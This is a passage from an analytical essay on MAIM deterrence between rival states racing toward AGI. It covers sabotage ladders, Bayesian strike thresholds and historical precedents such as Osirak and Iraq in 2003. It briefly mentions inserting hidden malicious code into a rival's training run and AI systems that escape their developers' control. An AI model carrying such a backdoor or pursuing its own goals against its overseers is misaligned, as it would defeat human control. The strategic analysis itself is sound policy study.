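Much of the sabotage on MAIM's lower rungs would be of this kind. B might know of a flaw in the software that coordinates A's training runs. If B proves that it knows, A's engineers will fix the flaw, and $s$ might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. B could also weaken its ability to detect the project by revealing it. If B sent A a photograph of the secret data center to prove that it knows the address, A might move the chips and start looking for the informant. Hendrycks and Schmidt's essay in TIME argues that for MAIM to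 work, the United States must make clear its position on destabilizing rival projects. It can do this much more safely in words than by demonstration.

Green and Long found in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more willing to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary might struggle to respond. Two Cold War cases in their earlier essay fit this pattern. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. Its interception methods were hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. By contrast, the United States allegedly had a program called Canopy Wing for disrupting the Soviet command system, including control over nuclear forces. It kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it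 targeted fairly easily.

By this reasoning, B might reveal one way into A's network if it had twenty, but not if it had only one. Software is also relatively quick to repair, and AI systems that find and fix flaws could speed up repairs, so most cyber capabilities would resemble Canopy Wing more than the intercepted radio calls.

B can openly threaten a missile strike, since A already knows B has missiles and can't patch a building against them. But a strike could start a war, which makes B less likely to carry it out. The threats B can display most easily are therefore among the hardest to believe, and A may never learn of the covert methods B would actually use. Verbal warnings may not solve this problem. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might mistake a serious one for a bluff.

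Green and Long suggest that a state can partly solve this problem by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them misleading technical information. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. B could try something similar by disrupting a training run and leaving A to guess the method. However, large clusters often fail on their own. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, so A might blame a subtle attack on faulty hardware and miss the warning. An attack too obvious to mistake for an accident would give A's engineers more to investigate.

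Secrecy can also confuse B's own government. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many participants aren't cleared to know about certain weapons and have to trust that the weapons will work. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Leaders who know so little about their own capabilities will struggle to decide what to threaten.

### Replies in favor of deterrence

Defenders of MAIM can answer that hiding uses up resources. If concealment lowers A's payoff by 2 in the original example, the limit falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state preparing for sabotage has to spend resources it could have used for research, even if nobody attacks. Delaney agrees that protecting American AI development would take a lot of time, effort and money, and might let China catch up.

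Delay costs the most to a state that badly wants to be first, so $K$ is likely to grow with $V$. This partly answers the worry that a huge prize would make A undeterrable. If hiding uses up 30% of the prize, whatever its size, the condition becomes

$$ds < \frac{0.7V}{V+C},$$

and the right-hand side can never reach 0.7. B's $ds$ of 0.72 would then deter A even if the prize were enormous and the penalty tiny. At 20%, the limit could rise to nearly 0.8 and the same threat could fail. Nobody has published a good estimate of this share. Spreading the work over 20 small sites might require about 1.8 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's extrapolation, but A might avoid much of that cost if its progress came mainly from better algorithms.

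A also cannot know whether its secret is safe. Fearon observes that a state facing capable hackers can't tell whether they have penetrated its systems, or whether a failure is sabotage or its own mistake. He thinks this could mildly favor peace, because it makes starting any complicated military operation riskier. A secret AI project is similarly complicated, and A may have to trust thousands of people and many suppliers.

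B can exploit this doubt without revealing anything. According to Delaney, China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. If A thought there was a 40% chance that its finished system would be useless for this reason, $V$ would fall from 10 to 6, and B would need a 61% chance of detection to deter A instead of 74%. An empty claim could stop working if B made it too often, or if A learned to test its models reliably.

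Uncertainty doesn't always favor deterrence, though. Suppose A thinks the chance of detection is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average is 60%, which gives a $ds$ of 0.54, and a leader who goes by averages will race. A cautious leader might focus on the 90% and hold back, so MAIM depends partly on the leader's temperament.

In a broader reply to the low-penalty objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if a state is determined to race. Rivals can steer the state toward safer methods by attaching their threats to especially dangerous ones, such as an intelligence recursion. The state also has to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. If it rejects negotiations and keeps hardening its project, the others learn that its intentions are hostile and can justify stronger measures.

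The claim about slowing the race holds up best when the project is secret, because A must spend resources on hiding it even if B never looks. The claim about learning A's intentions is much weaker, since B can't draw conclusions from A's refusal to negotiate over a project B doesn't know about.

Steering could also go wrong. Suppose a recursion is worth 10 to A and B has an 80% chance of detecting it, while a slower method is worth only 6 but B has a 30% chance of detecting it. With $s$ at 0.9 and $C$ at 5, the recursion has an expected value of −0.8 and the slower method about 3, so A chooses the slower one. This helps if the slower method is safer, but A chose it partly because it was harder to detect, and a method that is hard to detect can still be dangerous. To steer A toward safety, B would have to be better at detecting dangerous methods than harmless ones, and a recursion may look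 much like ordinary research from outside.

*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence will slow AI development without halting it permanently. Better algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without big data centers. As that happens, both $d$ and $K$ will fall. A patient state could obey the rules while B had an 80% chance of detecting a secret project, then start one when that chance fell below 74%.

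### Delaney's estimate and the secret breakout

Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of holding. The estimate depends on three steps, and what China can see affects all of them. First, China has to recognize that American AI could leave it powerless. Delaney expects China to watch closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be pursuing other approaches when the United States succeeds.

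Second, China has to decide when to attack. The United States could expand its projects in small steps, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Third, the sabotage has to hurt enough to make the United States back down. The United States might instead continue in hardened underground data centers or use distributed training. Delaney replies that compute is currently concentrated and fairly easy to attack.

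An American president deciding whether to race might multiply only the probabilities of the first two steps, 70% and 60%, which gives a 42% chance that China delays the project. That is well below the 0.67 limit in the original example. With a prize of 10, a 42% chance of being stopped would deter racing only if the loss were at least about 14. Delaney's six-month delay is also milder than the complete stop in the model, so the comparison, if anything, overstates the strength of deterrence.

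Delaney thinks a strong enough threat could deter the United States from racing. If US leaders considered it very likely that China would attack and that they would have to back down, he writes, the best US strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". The word "visibly" leaves open the option of racing in secret.

Delaney's 25% is his estimate of the chance that the threat slows AI development by at least six months. He considers separately whether the arrangement would survive for years or whether some state would attempt a secret breakout. Suppose, for illustration, that a breakout had a 10% chance of succeeding each year. An arrangement that had taken hold would then have a 59% chance of lasting five years. Multiplying by Delaney's 25% gives about a 15% chance that it takes hold and lasts that long. He thinks sound verification would make a stable arrangement more achievable.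 Without it, each state would be under pressure to defect first.

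## How poor information could lead to a preventive strike

State B also has to act on guesses. Suppose it suspects that a large site in A's territory houses a project that could soon give A a decisive lead. B may lose its chance to stop the project if it waits and the suspicion is right. But if it attacks and is wrong, it will have started a conflict, perhaps with a nuclear power, over a harmless site.

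Some American analysts want their government to prepare for this decision. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the possible measures include military strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes also wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes calling strikes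 the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

### The strike threshold

The amount of evidence B needs depends on what it could lose by attacking and by waiting. In a simple model, let

- $p$ be the probability that the site holds a dangerous project,
- $s$ the chance that a strike would stop such a project,
- $L$ what B loses if the project succeeds,
- $W$ what the strike costs B, including any retaliation, whether or not the suspicion was right.

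If B waits, its average loss is $pL$. If B strikes, it pays $W$ and still suffers the loss when the strike fails to stop a real project, so its average loss is $W + p(1-s)L$. Striking is better when

$$psL > W, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{W}{sL}.$$

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the probability of a dangerous program above which B would attack. Suppose B would lose 100 if A succeeded and 10 by striking, and a strike would work 80% of the time. A strike would then prevent an expected loss of 80, so the threshold is 10/80, or 12.5%. B would attack a site that it thought was probably harmless, because it would lose ten times as much from A's success as from striking.

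$W$ includes only harms that B cares about. A mistaken strike may kill A's technicians and cut a city's hospitals off from their computers, but these harms don't raise the threshold unless B objects to them or expects A to retaliate.

### Why most warnings could be false

Suppose B's analysts begin by giving the site a 5% chance of being dangerous. They then investigate it with a method that gives a warning for 70% of dangerous sites and, by mistake, for 20% of harmless ones. The method gives a warning. Bayes' rule combines the original suspicion with the new evidence:

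$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.156.$$

Of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be dangerous, and 35 of those would produce a warning. The other 950 would be harmless, but 190 of them would also produce a warning. Only 35 of the 225 warnings would be correct.

A probability of 15.6% is above the threshold, so B strikes. If B always followed this rule, about 84% of its strikes would hit harmless sites. B's leaders could understand this and still think they were making the right choice.

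William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, raised this objection to Stokes's proposal in less mathematical terms. He said that attacking data centers because of how China might or might not use them in the future would be extremely reckless, 华侨网 reported.

Better intelligence would reduce mistakes, but not in a simple way. The figures below use the same 5% starting point and 70% detection rate.

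| Harmless sites that trigger a warning | Chance that a warning is correct | B's decision after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | Strike |
| 5% | 42% | Strike |
| 20% | 16% | Strike |
| 30% | 11% | Wait |

At a 30% false alarm rate, B no longer trusts its warnings enough to act on them. Mistaken strikes are most common when B's intelligence is just reliable enough for B to act on it.

B could also check a second source before attacking. Suppose this source is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If it also gives a warning, the probability rises to 39%. If it finds nothing, which would happen about 72% of the time after a first warning, the probability falls to 6.5% and B calls off the strike. An instant check would reduce B's average loss from 13.1 to 9.6. A slower check would still be worth making unless the delay cut the strike's chance of success from 80%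 to below about 50%.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike on incomplete information. Delaney was less worried. Delaney wrote that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but that this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. A takeoff lasting months to years, Delaney added, would probably give China time to respond.

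In a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those procedures would also give an official the best chance to ask for a second source. The exercises are limited evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

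### When finding nothing does not reassure

Now suppose relations between A and B have worsened, and B's analysts start from a 15% suspicion. This is already above the threshold, so B will attack unless its investigation brings the figure below it. With a 70% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 6%, and good intelligence would then prevent a needless conflict.

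But suppose A's sites have become harder to examine, and B's method now detects only 30% of dangerous ones. If B finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.7}{0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.85 \times 0.8} \approx 0.134.$$

That is still above 12.5%, so B attacks whether or not it gets a warning. Neither the investigation nor A's restraint changes B's decision. A harmless site had an 80% chance of escaping attack with the better method, but it has no chance with this one, so A might as well race.

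American spies may be closer to the 30% detection rate than the 70% one. According to 华侨网, Stokes acknowledged that for decades the United States had not organized its intelligence agencies to obtain technological secrets by espionage.

A large military complex in Beijing shows how hard real evidence can be to interpret. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, raises the possibility that the complex conceals an AI campus. He writes that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and that the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction. The complex's official purpose would explain heavy security, and a nearby lake could cool any AI chips there and partly mask their heat.

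All of this would also be true of a command center with no AI project. If guards and tunnels are about as common at command centers as at secret AI sites, seeing them should hardly change B's estimate. Webster presents the idea as speculation. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he called a preliminary, non-specialist review, and he thinks the complex probably does serve as a hardened command center.

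He adds that a government running a secret AI program would try to hide any evidence. This is true, but assuming concealment can make a suspicion impossible to disprove. A search that finds nothing makes a secret project less likely only if it had a good chance of detecting one. If B assumes that A's concealment is perfect, no search can clear the site.

B would learn more by looking for something that an AI campus needs and a command center doesn't, such as a power supply of several hundred megawatts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B starts with a 2% suspicion, and that 80% of secret campuses have a visible supply of that size but only 5% of command centers do. Finding one would raise the probability to 25%, and finding none would lower it to 0.4%. B can therefore learn more from a single distinctive clue than from a long list of suspicious features.

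Attacking this site would also be unusually dangerous. If Webster is right that it is a command center, China could mistake a strike on hidden AI chips for an attempt to kill its military leadership. $W$ would then be far above 10, and B would need much stronger evidence than for an isolated data center.

### How hiding can also prevent a strike

Poor information makes an attack less likely to work as well as making the threat harder to rule out. If A spreads its project over many buildings and B knows only some of the addresses, $s$ might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The strike threshold rises to

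$$\frac{10}{0.3 \times 100} \approx 33\%.$$

Neither the 15.6% warning nor the 13.4% that remained after a fruitless search would now lead B to attack. B would be just as suspicious as before, but it would have less to gain from acting. According to a RAND analysis summarized in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

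B may respond by widening its targets from the two or three sites it has found to power stations, chip factories and every large data center it knows about. Suppose this raised the chance of success to 70% and doubled the cost to 20. The threshold would fall to 29%, only slightly below the threshold for the narrow strike. But if two warnings had raised the probability to 39%, B would choose the wide strike, because it would reduce B's average loss by 7.4 after its cost, compared with 1.8 for the narrow one. Dispersal would therefore make attacks rarer but potentially much larger.

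The period before A finishes dispersing its project is especially dangerous. Suppose B knows that a strike has an 80% chance of success today but will have only a 30% chance next year. A 15.6% probability is just enough to justify an attack today, but next year even a 39% probability would barely justify a narrow one. B might attack now because it expects to be unable to act on better evidence later. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have this kind of danger in mind when they advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

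### Theories of preventive war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the standard framework for these problems. War destroys lives and resources on both sides, so there should be some settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon explained why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that a state whose power is growing can't make a binding promise not to use that power later.

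Both reasons apply to hidden AI projects. If A is not racing, both A and B would be better off if B knew it. But A would deny having a project whether or not it had one, so B can't rely on the denial. If A is racing, it might offer to share the benefits of superintelligence with B in return for being left alone. But once A had superintelligence, B might have no way to hold A to the bargain.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied hidden weapons programs more directly in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state chooses whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. When its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and neither side fights. But the state has a reason to invest in secret if the rival might miss it. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrated the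 argument with the 2003 Iraq war.

They find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming at all, because a state that can stop a project easily needs less evidence to try. If strikes always worked, B would attack at a 10% probability that its rival was arming. If they worked half the time, it would wait for 20%.

Their model also shows how much MAIM depends on observability. The threat of attack can prevent a race without anyone carrying it out when information is good, but it can leave the states with secret projects and mistaken attacks when information is poor. The model doesn't establish how good the information about AI has to be, and it leaves out some relevant factors, such as the chance that A loses control of its own system.

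*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* quotes the paper's four main variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how strongly leaders believe conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to $L$, $s$ and $W$. A belief that conflict is inevitable also raises $L$, because B then expects A to use any advantage it gains. B's decision also depends on $p$, which represents its uncertainty about whether A has a dangerous project.

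After considering three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A strike would look worthwhile only to leaders who expected a large and lasting shift in power and thought they could prevent it without starting a general war. A leader who thinks AGI will spread slowly through the economy, as most technologies have, has time to catch up and little reason to attack.

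Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their paper, reports the same finding. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would have better cyberweapons and defenses, giving it a higher $s$ and a lower $W$ than a state falling behind. People discussing MAIM usually imagine the weaker competitor sabotaging the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger may come after a secret breakout succeeds, when the winner looks for other states' hidden projects and has to interpret the same kinds of ambiguous evidence.

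### What a rival's AI could do

The threshold is very sensitive to how much B thinks it could lose. The following cases all assume that a strike has an 80% chance of working.

| B's beliefs | $L$ | $W$ | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 10 | 12.5% |
| A's success would be catastrophic | 1,000 | 10 | 1.25% |
| A's success would bring only limited power | 20 | 10 | 62.5% |
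| A strike carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war costing 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 75% |

In the catastrophic case, B would attack even after a fairly good search had found nothing. If B initially sees a 5% chance that its rival has a hidden program, and its search has a 70% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 1.9%.

Fearon thinks many discussions of AGI lead to this result by assuming AGI could do almost anything. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that if AGI had no limits, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary. He therefore tries to identify what even a superintelligent system would struggle to do.

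His main example is escaping nuclear retaliation. A could do this by attacking only if it found and destroyed B's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that A could never rehearse, and B could add decoys to make it harder. A defense would have to stop every means of delivery. Even with a perfect missile shield, A would have to worry about bombs that B had smuggled into its cities or weapons such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

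Fearon argues that as long as some of B's warheads might get through, A's greater wealth and better conventional weapons do little to help it conquer B or make B surrender vital interests. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much stronger states. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more may bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

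By this argument, B has two reasons not to strike. It has less to fear from A's AI, so $L$ is lower, and A's own nuclear weapons make an attack more dangerous, so $W$ is higher. Together these are probably the best reasons to think that a deliberate missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers is unlikely.

Fearon's argument doesn't cover AI systems that pursue their own goals, on which he says he has no considered view. If B fears that A will lose control of its AI, B's nuclear deterrent offers little reassurance, because there may be no government left to deter. $L$ could then be very large even if Fearon is right about everything else.

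Leaders may also disagree with him. In his chapter of the same volume, Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI affect stability more than the facts do. He cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He can also imagine Chinese leaders not wanting to attack American AI, because they expect to copy it and put it to better use, or because they doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

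Different governments could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capabilities can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that existing measures of them are often wrong. After a hidden cyberattack, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems, and both sides could then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if no such strike was possible. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to attempt a premeditated nuclear first strike, but he too worries about mutual fear during an intense crisis.

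Low-cost attacks are harder to rule out than missile strikes. Mueller notes that a state may try an attack that costs almost nothing even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose B could tamper with a training run at a cost of 1, with a 40% chance of stopping the project. B's threshold for attacking would be 2.5%, so a 5% suspicion would be enough even without any warning. States could therefore frequently sabotage projects that pose no danger, even if war is unlikely. Mueller warns that small conflicts can grow into large ones.

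### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Her chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes it as a time of deep uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, intentions and limits. When a state can't tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which alarms the rival. The state may eventually decide that striking soon is better than falling behind. Kreps sees a precedent in the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was still unsure what the other would do.

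She concludes that a fast, fairly open race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. States would spend less time guessing, and AGI itself might help leaders predict how a rival would react to a move. Her proposal assumes governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, but it doesn't require companies to publish their full designs.

In the model, that openness would raise the detection rate and reduce false alarms. But a state attempting a secret breakout would remove the signs that Kreps relies on. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

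Without openness, speed would probably make B's position worse, because its information would go out of date sooner and it would have less time to consult a second source. Brundage also regards speed itself as a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest as a case for visibility, and it gives B little reason to welcome a fast race that it can't watch.

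### Does MAIM make a mistaken attack more likely?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that MAIM could lead to premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race itself. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

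RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports part of this reply. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in a single round each side does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage can arise without any doctrine. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

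The threshold model also supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the danger predates MAIM. B's fear of losing the race, its initial suspicion and its limited view of A's sites would all exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a doctrine can still affect the danger by changing some of these quantities and others in the model.

MAIM's escalation ladder could reduce mistakes by giving B milder options than a missile strike. After the first warning, there was a 15.6% chance that A's site was dangerous. At that probability, a missile strike would reduce B's average loss by 2.4 after its cost. Tampering with the training run, at a cost of 1 and with a 40% chance of success, would reduce it by 5.2. B would therefore tamper, and would prefer missiles only if the probability rose above 22.5%. That threshold is nearly double the 12.5% or so at which B would strike if it couldn't tamper. If A's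 cyber defenses became almost impossible to break, the threshold would fall back to about 12.5%.

Successful deterrence would help even more. If the threat of sabotage deterred most states from racing, B might start from a 2% suspicion instead of 5%. The same warning would then raise the probability to only 6.7%, too low for a missile strike. But B would have to know that the threat was working, which is difficult when A could be hiding a project.

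Other parts of the proposal would have the opposite effect. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, making it easier for states to justify at home and abroad. This would lower $W$. If it fell from 10 to 6, the threshold for a missile strike would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%, and B might act on warnings it would once have ignored. For instance, with a 40% false alarm rate, a warning would mean only an 8.4% chance that the site was dangerous, but that would now be enough to justify a strike unless B had a milder option.

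Under MAIM, states are also supposed to leave their projects vulnerable, which keeps $s$ high. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, making attacks easier leads to more attacks on states that have done nothing wrong. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI development resilient for similar reasons. Clark noted that Burdette and Demelash recommended "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to discourage attacks. These measures would raise the strike threshold, but they would also make a rival's projects harder to observe, and B would have more reason to worry about what it had missed.

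Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is therefore right about the source of the danger but incomplete as a defense of MAIM. Their version of the proposal includes transparency and verification as well as threats. If transparency and verification cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 5%, a state that attacked after every warning would hit one in twenty harmless sites instead of one in five. If states adopted only the threats, B would find an attack easier to justify and would have worse information, because its rivals would have more reason to hide their programs.

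## What hidden weapons programs of the past show

Governments have already had to decide how to respond to weapons programs they knew little about. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons program for about sixteen years. Iraq built a secret nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that no longer existed.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

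In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but doesn't provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their own biological weapons program. From 1973 they ran much of it through Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

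Western governments got one strong clue in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a closed military laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The CIA consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

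The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and never attacked. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings throughout this period, but the images couldn't show whether the fermenters inside were growing vaccines or weapons. The West learned more from one senior scientist, Pasechnik, than from a decade of surveillance. But he chose when to come forward, and a state with a deadline can't rely on a defector arriving in time.

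### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

Iraq's reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, was never secret. France supplied it, and French technicians and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to the site. Israel thought Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and tried milder measures before bombing it. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) recounts that Israel filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French plant in April 1979. The agents may also have murdered three engineers. These actions resemble the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, but Iraq continued with the reactor. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it before it began operating.

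Experts knew the reactor's design but still disagreed widely about how much plutonium it could make. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. The most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed anywhere from less than a year to about five years to make enough for one, depending on whose estimate was right.

After the strike, Saddam Hussein freed the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities and to block the heat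 that reconnaissance might detect.

Reiter concludes that Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor achieved little and may have made matters worse. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in view of foreign technicians. France would then have cut off the fuel. In his view, after Israel destroyed a facility that outsiders could watch, Iraq replaced it with a hidden program.

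Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the Osirak strike Reiter discusses at length, argued that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which Iraq had not mastered by 1991. *The Begin Doctrine*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, similarly credits the strikes on Iraq and Syria with much longer delays than technical problems might have caused. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses newer Iraqi sources, finds that the attack made Iraq take a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed before.

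Saddam may have decided to build a bomb before the strike. Reiter reports that he ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979, which would mean that the strike expanded an existing effort rather than started a new one. But the source for that order is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. The strike probably pushed the program underground, but it is hard to say how much of the program's growth to 7,000 scientists was due to the strike rather than the war.

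American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear program. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors found more than twenty after the war. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some facilities escaped the bombing partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Outsiders uncovered the program a few years before it might have succeeded, and did so because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

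### The false alarm of 2003

American analysts had missed so much before 1991 that they were ready to believe Iraq was still hiding something. Iraq gave them more reason to believe this by concealing its biological weapons program until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected and Iraq released a large cache of documents. Kamal also told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. His claim was broadly true, but few Western analysts concluded that Iraq had disarmed.

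UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002, with little fresh information, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They relied partly on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges but experts at the Department of Energy thought were for rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories came largely from an informant code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied.

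Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. Many officials had assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them well.

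The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The false alarm gave the war's advocates their main public argument, but it doesn't fully explain the war, since some of them wanted to remove Saddam in any case.

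The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A state can therefore mislead one rival with a bluff intended for another. An AI company's boasts to investors could mislead a foreign government in the same way.

### Syria's reactor and China's bomb

In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because Syria had hidden the reactor behind false walls and a false roof. In the spring of 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building and shared them with the United States.

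The photographs gave American intelligence high confidence that the building contained a reactor, but it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the Air Force could easily have destroyed the target but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would have caused "severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing itself that September.

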